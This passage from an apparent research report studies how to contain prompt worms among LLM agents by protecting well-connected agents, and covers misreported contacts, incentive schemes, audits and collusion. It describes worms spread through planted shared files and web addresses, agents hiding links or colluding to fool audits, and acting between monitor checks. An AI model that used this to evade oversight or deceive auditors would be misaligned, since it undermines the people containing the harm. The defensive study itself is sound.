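Ordinary agents that overstate their connections can use up protection meant for hubs. Suppose the operator can protect 50 agents, and some ordinary agents report 40 contacts, as the real hubs do. The operator can't tell them apart, so it chooses at random among all the agents reporting 40. At p = 0.1, the protection fails on average once 76 ordinary agents (8% of them) make this false claim. At p = 0.2, 15 are enough.

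It takes fewer false reports to defeat the protection if they claim more contacts than the real hubs have. If ordinary agents each claim 100 contacts, a ranking by reported contacts puts them ahead of every real hub, and 31 of them are enough to defeat the protection at p = 0.1, or 12 at p = 0.2.

The damage depends heavily on how many agents the operator can protect. The next table shows R at p = 0.1 when 75 ordinary agents pose as hubs.

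| Agents protected | R with true reports | R with 75 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 125 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If the operator protects 125 agents, it covers every agent that claims to be a hub, and the lies only add to the expense. False claims to be a hub are therefore less dangerous than hidden hubs if protecting an agent takes little effort and causes little disruption. Giving 75 extra agents a warning paragraph takes almost no effort, but quarantining them could stop a good deal of a firm's work.

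An attacker might make false claims to draw protection away from the real hubs, but an owner could also publish false connections for defensible reasons. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) and *Illusion* (2026) both propose disguising the links between agents, because the arrangement of links can be valuable intellectual property as well as a guide for attackers. The attacker in the first paper doesn't need a published map, because it can send queries that make the system reveal what its internal agents wrote.

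A disguise good enough to fool an attacker would probably fool an outside coordinator too. If every agent in the example network padded its list to 40 contacts, the coordinator could do no better than choose at random and would have to protect 351 agents instead of 21 at p = 0.1. Owners who use such a disguise would need to give the coordinator the real map privately.

### When agents report on each other

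Nomination doesn't use what hubs say about themselves. A hub that claims 4 contacts still appears on 40 other agents' lists. At p = 0.1, the example network therefore still needs only 73 nominations, which protect about 66 agents, no matter how many hubs lie about their own counts.

Nomination is less effective if the agents asked conceal the hubs. If half the agents refuse to name a hub and name an ordinary contact instead, the operator needs about 142 nominations, roughly twice as many, and protects about 130 agents. Once about 85% of agents refuse, a hub is no more likely to be named than any other agent, and nomination loses its advantage over random choice.

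Agents would refuse on that scale only if they coordinated or had a common cause, such as a shared instruction never to disclose important partners. Businesses might well give their agents that instruction. For example, suppliers that depend on one large scheduling agent might not want to reveal that.

Ranking agents by self-reported counts protects better than nomination unless the reports are badly wrong. With 66 agents protected under either method, ranking does worse only when at least 32 of the 50 hubs hide contacts. If contacts are omitted at random, the two methods perform equally well only when about 99% of all contacts are missing. At that point, an agent ranks high if it reports any contact at all, and the chance of that rises with its true number of contacts, as does its chance of being nominated.

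### Old reports and badly chosen questions

An accurate report can mislead an operator who uses it after the agent's connections have changed. Suppose that each month a tenth of the hubs become ordinary agents and as many ordinary agents become hubs. An operator who keeps protecting the original 50 hubs holds R below 1 for eight months at p = 0.1, but for only two months at p = 0.2. Epidemiologists face the same problem because contact records often arrive late. In *Predicting Epidemic Risk from Past Temporal Contact Data*, Valdano, Poletto and colleagues (2015) asked how well old records can predict who is at risk in a new outbreak.

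An operator can also lose protection by asking agents the wrong question, even if they answer truthfully. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) examined Moltbook by deleting agents from its map and measuring the largest group that remained connected. Deleting a random 5% left a group 94% the size of the original network. Deleting the 5% that received interactions from the most others left 73%, and deleting the 5% that initiated interactions with the most others left 59%. Deleting 20% in each of these ways left 78%, 49% and 15%, respectively.

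An operator who asked Moltbook's agents how many others reply to them would therefore be led to the second group, even if every agent answered honestly. These figures measure how well the network stays connected, not how far a worm would spread through it, so the actual loss of protection could be larger or smaller. The gap is wide enough that an operator should ask for both counts.

### Tests on incomplete maps of people

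In *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020) compared ways of choosing whom to protect when only part of the network is known. Strategies that rank everyone in the known network, such as protecting the people with the most contacts, were the best in most cases. Protecting contacts whom people nominate prevented more infections only when a very large share of the data was missing.

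That agrees with the arithmetic for random omissions in the example network. But the example makes ranking look more reliable than it is, because its hubs have ten times as many contacts as any other agent. Where the number of contacts varies gradually from agent to agent, a few omissions are enough to change the ranking.

The second test concerns people who report one kind of connection while the disease spreads along another. Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues (2015), in *Limits of Friendship Networks in Predicting Epidemic Risk*, used data from the review site Yelp. They built the network of reported ties from the friends that users declare on the site. As a stand-in for physical encounters, they linked two users whenever both had reviewed the same business on the same day.

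The two networks had almost no links in common. Among the 72,786 users with at least one friend and one encounter, 87% had not encountered any of their friends. On average, 1.7% of the people a user had befriended or encountered were in both groups. When the researchers simulated a disease spreading through encounters, the friendship network predicted poorly which individuals would catch it.

Protecting users' friends worked much better than protecting users at random, and protecting people they had encountered worked best. The researchers protected between 1% and 15% of users, chosen in one of three ways: at random, by picking a random friend of a random user, or by picking someone a random user had encountered. Without protection, 60% of simulated outbreaks reached at least 0.1% of the population. Each additional 1% of users protected lowered that share by about 0.5 percentage points when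 users were chosen at random and by about 4 when they were chosen through friends. Choosing through encounters brought the average size of the outbreaks that took off close to zero with 10% of users protected, while choosing through friends required 15%.

Using a contact list that was almost entirely wrong therefore meant protecting 50% more people. The increase was probably no larger because people with many friends also tended to have many encounters, even if those encounters were with different people (the correlation between the two counts was 0.34). Nomination relies only on that tendency. For agents, a declared list of business partners might similarly lead to the busy agents even if it omitted most of the routes along which harm travels, provided that agents with many partners also read and write many shared files.

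Coviello and colleagues also found that they could keep predictions based on friendship reasonably accurate by replacing the predicted set of infected users with the real one at regular intervals. The predictions held up between checks even at the longest interval, 50 steps in a simulation of 500. An operator with a poor map of agents' connections might get a similar benefit from periodically checking which agents are actually affected.

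### Planning for several possible maps

The most direct study of acting on an inaccurate map of connections comes from HIV prevention. *Towards Scalable Network-Based Interventions for HIV Treatment and Prevention via R2C-Agent* (Kangaslahti, van Heerden and colleagues, 2026) considers a health service that can't observe who might infect whom, but can observe who referred whom to a study. The referrals contain both kinds of error. Some follow friendships that carry no risk of infection, and most real contacts are missing because each person accepts only one referral.

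The researchers used data on 1,386 people, 248 of whom had HIV, and the 3,793 ties between them, 1,381 of which carried a risk of transmission. They simulated the referrals, then chose whom to help with each of two interventions. One gave people with HIV intensive treatment so that they could no longer infect others, and the other gave preventive medicine to people without HIV. For each intervention, they added up, over all budget sizes, how many more infections occurred than if the planner had known the true contacts.

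| How the planner chose | Extra infections, treatment | Extra infections, preventive medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Helped nobody | 373.0 | 405.7 |
| At random | 269.1 | 130.8 |
| Most ties in the referral network | 119.2 | 65.3 |
| Treated the referral network as the true one | 121.8 | 50.3 |
| R2C-Agent | 53.8 | 35.8 |

Planning as if the referral network were correct eliminated more than half of the loss from choosing at random. R2C-Agent did better still by generating 50 contact networks that could have produced the observed referrals and picking the people whose protection works best across all of them. With only five networks, the extra infections in the treatment task rose from 53.8 to 101.3, and with one network to 240.4, close to the result of random choice.

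A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose there are two possible networks, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. One action is worth 5 in the first network and 1 in the second, and the other is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Planning for the likelier network leads to the first action, which is worth 3.4 on average, but the second is worth 4.6 on average. R2C-Agent's networks had more wrong or missing links than the referral network, about 1,720 compared with 1,290, but led to better decisions.

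R2C-Agent fell furthest behind the fully informed planner when the budget covered 10–20% of the eligible people. With a larger budget, choosing some of the wrong people matters less. This is a problem for targeted intervention among agents, which is appealing because it protects only a small share of the network. The false claims in the example network also did the most harm when the operator could protect only about as many agents as there were hubs.

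The researchers also added contacts that nobody had reported, up to 50% of the true number, including some to people outside the study. Infections rose for every method, but R2C-Agent kept its advantage. At the highest level, it had 20.8 extra infections, compared with 76.2 for random choice. The results come from one dataset and simulated referrals, and the researchers trained R2C-Agent on one half of that dataset and tested it on the other. Results could be worse in a population that refers people differently.

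### How agents' errors differ from people's

R2C-Agent needs a sample that records both the reports and the true contacts. Such samples are rare for people, and the researchers had to simulate theirs. Any platform that logs agents' messages could easily produce one. An operator could then train a similar model and apply it to reports from agents on other platforms, though those agents may leave out different contacts.

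Agents' errors are likely to be worse in other respects, partly because agents running the same model may all make the same omissions. Suppose each hub in the example network has a 40% chance of reporting too few contacts to be noticed. If the hubs err independently, as people mostly do, about 20 go unnoticed, and the chance that 30 or more do is about 0.3%, so the protection nearly always holds at p = 0.1. If the hubs all err together, the average number unnoticed is the same, but the protection fails completely 40% of the time.

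An injected instruction can also change what an agent reports about its contacts, whereas illness doesn't make people lie about whom they met. If an operator waits until a large outbreak to ask for contacts, the attacker may already control the hubs' answers, so reports made before the outbreak are more useful than fresh ones.

Even honest reports would miss some routes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a run with 30 agents in which one agent read a planted file but never took up the harmful goal in it. The file stayed in the shared workspace, where three other agents read it and took up the goal. Those three and the agents they then affected accounted for 25 of the 28 affected agents. The first agent had done nothing wrong and had nothing to report. The researchers couldn't identify a source for the remaining three affected agents, even from the logs.

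The same study suggests that an agent's position may matter little in a small, busy team. Among agents that had taken at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually took up the goal. Position mainly affected when an agent first encountered the harm. Protecting the right agents in such a team might leave more time for cleaning, but accurate reports alone wouldn't keep the rest safe.

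Few human diseases cross a given contact 90% of the time, but prompt worms can come close in a receptive network. In the chain tests of *AgentWorm*, the version that spread through web addresses survived each hop 86% of the time. That is well above the 51% at which protecting every hub in the example network stops being enough. The operator would have to lower the transmission probability p for every agent before the accuracy of the reports made a difference.

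## Can agents and their operators be led to report truthfully?

A coordinator collects reports of agents' contacts and decides which agents to protect. An operator's reasons for lying depend on how the coordinator uses those reports. If the coordinator quarantines the best-connected agents or bills their operators for screening, an operator gains by reporting too few contacts. If the coordinator offers free protection, or if a marketplace ranks busy agents higher, the operator gains by reporting too many. An attacker who has hijacked an agent can gain either way, by hiding a well-connected agent or by drawing protection towards agents that don't matter.

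The coordinator can therefore influence which lies it receives. Offering hubs free screening instead of quarantine encourages false claims to be a hub rather than attempts to hide one, and the false claims do less damage when protection takes little effort. But the offer won't persuade an operator who thinks screening will slow its agent down, and it doesn't help if screening is too weak and the hubs have to be cut off.

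### Why hub operators have the least reason to help

Even if honesty carries no penalty, the operators whose reports matter most get the smallest share of the benefit from reporting. In the example network at p = 0.1, with 30 of the 50 hubs protected, an outbreak affects about 13 agents on average if it starts at an unprotected hub and about two if it starts at an ordinary agent. If all affected agents suffer equally, the hub's operator bears about a thirteenth of the damage and the ordinary agent's operator bears roughly half.

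Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a general version of this result for financial firms. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. In their model, each firm decides how much to spend on prevention and counts only its own losses. Together, the firms spend too little, and each firm's shortfall is proportional to how much it endangers its neighbours. The parameters are illustrative, so the model supports the direction of the effect but not its size. In the model, a compulsory minimum level of prevention closes the gap.

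Operators also have too little reason to report truthfully, because most of the benefit goes to other operators. A compulsory minimum for every agent avoids this problem because nobody has to report contacts. A minimum that applied only to agents with more than 20 contacts would give a hub's operator a reason to report 20 or fewer.

### Paying for true reports

A coordinator could pay operators to tell the truth. *Incentive Compatible Influence Maximization in Social Networks and Application to Viral Marketing* (Mohite and Narahari, 2018) studies a company that gives a product to a few people and hopes they will recommend it to their friends. The company knows who is friends with whom, but has to ask how likely each person is to persuade each friend.

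Each person in the model wants to persuade as many friends as possible. In the paper's example, the company can choose one person to start with. If everyone is honest, it chooses a person called j, and the product reaches eight people. Another person, k, persuades only one friend, because j has already reached the other. If k falsely claims to have no influence over that one friend, the company chooses someone else. The product then reaches only seven people, but k persuades two.

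The lie helps k even though the company never chooses k. An operator can likewise gain from reports that don't affect its own treatment, for example by nominating a rival's agent for quarantine.

Mohite and Narahari remove the temptation to misreport by paying each person for what everyone else achieves. In the example, k receives 7 units on top of the one friend it persuades, and would end up with less if the company started with anyone but j. This gives k the same interests as the company. Truthful reporting is guaranteed only if the company finds the exact best starting group, which is too hard to calculate for large networks.

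Their other scheme asks the people at both ends of a link for the same probability, and pays each according to how well their answer predicts the other's. If one person reports z and the other reports w, a standard scoring rule gives the first person

w × (2z − S) + (1 − w) × (2(1 − z) − S), where S = z² + (1 − z)²

Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the other person reports it honestly. Reporting 0.3 earns 0.58, reporting 0.4 earns 0.56 and reporting 0.5 earns 0.50, so the honest report earns the most.

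But this holds only if the other person is honest. If both report zero, each earns 1, over 70% more than they would by telling the truth. Mohite and Narahari noticed that standard rules pay the maximum when nobody has any influence, and designed a rule that pays nothing for such links. But under their rule, two people earn the most by both reporting a probability of 1, whatever the true probability is. So colluding agents would gain by hiding links under the standard rule and by inventing them under the new one.

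The payments are also very large. To outweigh anything a lie could gain, the scheme multiplies the scores by an amount that grows with the square of the number of links. If people round their answers to the nearest 10%, the multiplier, in units of the value of persuading one friend, is 800 for someone with 4 links and 80,000 for someone with 40. The proof covers the worst case, so smaller payments might be enough in practice.

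A coordinator trying to contain a worm also lacks the complete list of who is linked to whom that the company starts with. It would have to ask both ends of each possible link whether the link exists and how much content crosses it.

### Leaving agents unsure which lie would pay

Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, discourage lying without paying anyone. Theirs is the pricing study in which errors in reported contact counts compound along a chain. A planner sets a subsidy for each of several activities, the same for every firm, and wants to maximise the firms' total welfare. Each firm benefits from its neighbours' efforts and keeps its own costs private. The planner doesn't know the network and repeats these steps:

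1. Pick a firm at random.
2. From that firm, follow two random chains of contacts, each of random length.
3. Collect the number of contacts of the firms along each chain.
4. Ask the chosen firm and the firms at the ends of the chains how the current subsidies suit them.
5. Adjust the subsidies slightly in the direction the answers suggest.

Each round gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average, so the subsidies approach their best values over many rounds.

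A chosen firm would like to move the subsidies in its own favour. Its answer affects them in two opposing ways, and the numbers of contacts along the chains determine which effect is larger. The firm gains by exaggerating in one direction if those numbers are high and in the other if they are low. The planner therefore withholds the true numbers, so the firm can't tell which lie would help.

A firm can still guess the numbers if the planner withholds them, so the planner sends it several sets and says that only one is real. One decoy is low enough that one kind of lie would backfire, and another is high enough that the opposite lie would. A firm that judges each answer by its worst possible outcome will then tell the truth, apart from a small deviation that shrinks with the size of the adjustments.

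Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations of 1,000 agents with about ten contacts each. No agents told the truth without decoys, 50–59% did with randomly chosen decoys, and all did with carefully designed ones. The researchers programmed the agents to judge each answer by its worst outcome, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how a language model would respond to decoys.

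Honest answers didn't always lead to better subsidies. With the weakest network effects and the smallest differences between agents, designed decoys cut the average error from 22% to 0.2%. With the strongest network effects, decoys didn't reduce the error (8.6% without them, 8.9% with them), because stronger effects make each round's estimate noisier.

The guarantee also needs several assumptions:

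- Network effects are small, and each firm's benefits follow a particular quadratic formula.
- A firm cares only about the next adjustment, and expects other firms' preferences to match its own on average.
- A firm can lie only by scaling its preferences up or down within known limits. With several activities, it could combine lies, so the planner has to ask about one activity at a time.
- Firms dislike ambiguity. A firm that focuses on its best possible outcome will lie, and so will one that averages the signals into a single guess.

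The paper also considers firms that judge their options by a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. If costs differ between firms by up to a factor of two, its formula implies that even the best decoys guarantee honesty only when firms put more than about 80% of the weight on the worst outcome.

Changing the method's goal from welfare to an R below 1 would not be enough to apply it to outbreaks. The decoys protect answers about preferences, but the planner accepts the reported numbers of contacts as true, and operators have reason to falsify those numbers when the goal is containment.

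Overreporting and underreporting would also both have to be risky. In the pricing problem, telling the truth is the safe choice. In an outbreak, a hub that reports only 4 of its 40 contacts will probably be left alone, so a cautious operator would lie. The coordinator therefore has to penalize underreporting. A platform could do this by delivering messages only over declared links, much as the Pilot Protocol lets two agents communicate only after a registered handshake. The hub would then lose the 36 contacts it left out. Its operator could still move that traffic to email or shared files, so the rule would work best where the platform is hard to replace.

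### Comparing reports from both ends of a link

A coordinator can also check reports against usage records. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose rules for collecting such records in a marketplace for AI agents. They want the records for ranking agents by popularity and performance, but the records would also show who contacts whom.

At the end of each reporting period, typically an hour or a day, each agent files a signed record for each agent it called and each type of task. The record gives the number of calls and summarises their success, quality, delay, cost and risk. The agent that received the calls may confirm how many it received. The marketplace compares the two counts, audits a random 1–5% of links in each period and penalises agents that misreport.

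Comparing reports from both ends of each link makes a hub much harder to hide. Suppose 30 hubs in the example network report only 4 contacts each, which is enough to defeat protection based on self-reports at p = 0.1. If the coordinator counts a link whenever either end reports it, the only links that can disappear are those between two lying hubs, about a fifth of each hub's links. Each lying hub would still show about 32 contacts and rank far above the ordinary agents.

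But under the same rule, agents can inflate a rival's count. If 36 fake agents each claim to have called an ordinary agent, that agent looks like a hub and might be quarantined. Counting only links that both ends confirm would prevent this, but a hub could then hide by not reporting its links. A mismatch is therefore better used to trigger an audit than to decide which end is lying.

The proposed records are too weak for this comparison. Confirmation is optional and gives only a total for each type of task, so it can reveal that calls are missing but not who made them. The marketplace also treats a missing record as no calls, so an agent that doesn't report looks like one with no outgoing links.

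### Audits and signatures

An audit compares a report with the agents' logs, for instance by matching coded identifiers of individual calls. If a hub hides 36 of its links and auditors sample 1% of the links in a platform's own message log, they have a 30% chance of picking at least one hidden link. Sampling 5% raises the chance to 84%. An agent that hides only one link has a 1% chance of being caught in the smaller sample and a 5% chance in the larger one.

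A penalty deters lying only if it exceeds the gain from the lie divided by the chance of being caught. At a 1% audit rate, the penalty must exceed a little over three times the gain for the hub, but 100 times the gain for the agent with one hidden link. Random audits are therefore much better at deterring operators from hiding hubs than from hiding a single link between two groups.

If the marketplace has no log of its own, it can sample only reported links, so it will never audit a link that neither end reports.

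Nagaraj and Lee study monitors that check an agent at intervals, and they recommend scheduling checks in regular time slots with a random shift within each slot. Evenly spaced checks leave the shortest gaps, but an agent that learns the schedule can act between them. Nagaraj and Lee also show that adding monitors with the same blind spot as the existing ones does little to improve detection there, which is a reason not to rely on many copies of one model as auditors.

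Signatures show which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the record is true. Under Krishanamachari and Rajesh's rules, a later record replaces an earlier one for the same period, and the marketplace accepts late records for up to two more periods. An attacker who gained control of an agent and its key could therefore replace the agent's most recent honest records. To support containment, the marketplace should keep every version.

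Zhang and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need logs. The agents at the ends of the random chains compare the chosen agent's answer with its observed behaviour, and the planner rejects the answer if the average mismatch is too large. Collusion is harder when the checkers are chosen at random than when they are always the agent's neighbours. Halving the error that can go undetected takes four times as many chains, and the proof assumes that nobody colludes.

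### What colluding agents can still hide

| Check | What it can catch | What two colluding agents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing both ends' reports | A link that only one end omits or invents | Omit or invent the link between them |
| Auditing a sample against agents' logs | Reports that contradict the logs | Delete the same entries from both logs |
| Signed records | Forged records, or later changes to a record | Sign a false record, or sign nothing |
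| Platform's own log | Any unreported message on the platform | Communicate elsewhere |

Two colluding agents can hide only the link between them, which barely changes a hub's link count. To pass as an ordinary agent, a hub would need about 36 of its contacts to leave their links to it out of their reports too. But a few links can matter a lot if they connect two groups. In the earlier example of a firm's sales and finance teams, the go-between and three finance agents could together hide every link between the teams.

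Collusion is easiest when one operator runs the agents at both ends of a link, because no outsider has to cooperate. A company that runs a hub and most of the hub's contacts could hide nearly all of the hub's links.

Colluding agents can also repeatedly call each other to appear popular. Krishanamachari and Rajesh name this usage pumping. It can pass every check because the calls are real and the records match. The marketplace can look for tightly connected groups with sudden spikes in calls. It can also give new identities little influence at first, so that penalised agents gain less by returning under new names.

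A worm could produce the same effect without any agreement between operators. If it changes what agents report, comparing the reports from both ends of each link can miss exactly the links it has crossed, because the agents at both ends are affected. Records stored outside the agents' control before the outbreak would still show the older links, but not those the agents created afterwards.

### Who could collect and check the reports

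Krishanamachari and Rajesh would start with individual marketplaces, whose operators can set the reporting rules, run audits and reward honest agents with better visibility. Combining reports from several marketplaces would be harder because nobody controls the incentives in all of them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes shared systems that could support such an effort. An agent identifier would distinguish each running copy of an agent and could link temporary sub-agents to the agent that created them. Identity binding would connect an agent to the person or company behind it. A trusted intermediary could hold that information and release it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A coordinator could then learn that one company runs the agents at both ends of a link, and treat their matching reports with more suspicion.

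Certificates could record which tools an agent can use and how closely people supervise it. Chan and colleagues warn that certifying whether an agent has interacted with a particular other agent could be impractical or invasive. Certificates are therefore better suited to confirming that an agent has a given protection than to confirming its list of contacts.

They also propose separate channels for agents' traffic to online services. If a worm spread, a service could close its agent channel without affecting human users or needing to know which agents were connected. This would work only if most agents used the channel. The proposals also include systems for people and agents to report incidents, which would give a coordinator a source besides the affected agent's operator.

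Whoever checks the reports also needs oversight. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek a certificate. Voluntary reporting of agents' connections could likewise attract untrustworthy participants if a good record brought in business and nobody checked it.

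Compulsory reporting would reach operators who would never volunteer, but it could backfire. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, spending more on detection leads a strategic attacker to shift its effort to harm that detection can't stop. A duty to report logged links could similarly push traffic into channels without logs. If a regulator fined operators whenever their reports disagreed with their logs, the easiest way to avoid a fine would be to keep fewer logs. These predictions come from theory and from reasoning about incentives, and the TRUSTe case concerned a voluntary scheme, so this evidence doesn't show how large the effect would be.

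A regulator could reduce these risks by requiring a minimum standard of logging, tolerating small discrepancies, as Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose, and treating a prompt correction more leniently than an omission found by an audit. It would still struggle to tell an operator who hid a link from one who never knew about it. Nagaraj and Lee's compulsory minimum level of prevention would not require the regulator to make that distinction. An operator could lie about installing the protection, but an auditor could test each agent for it without asking which other agents it contacts.
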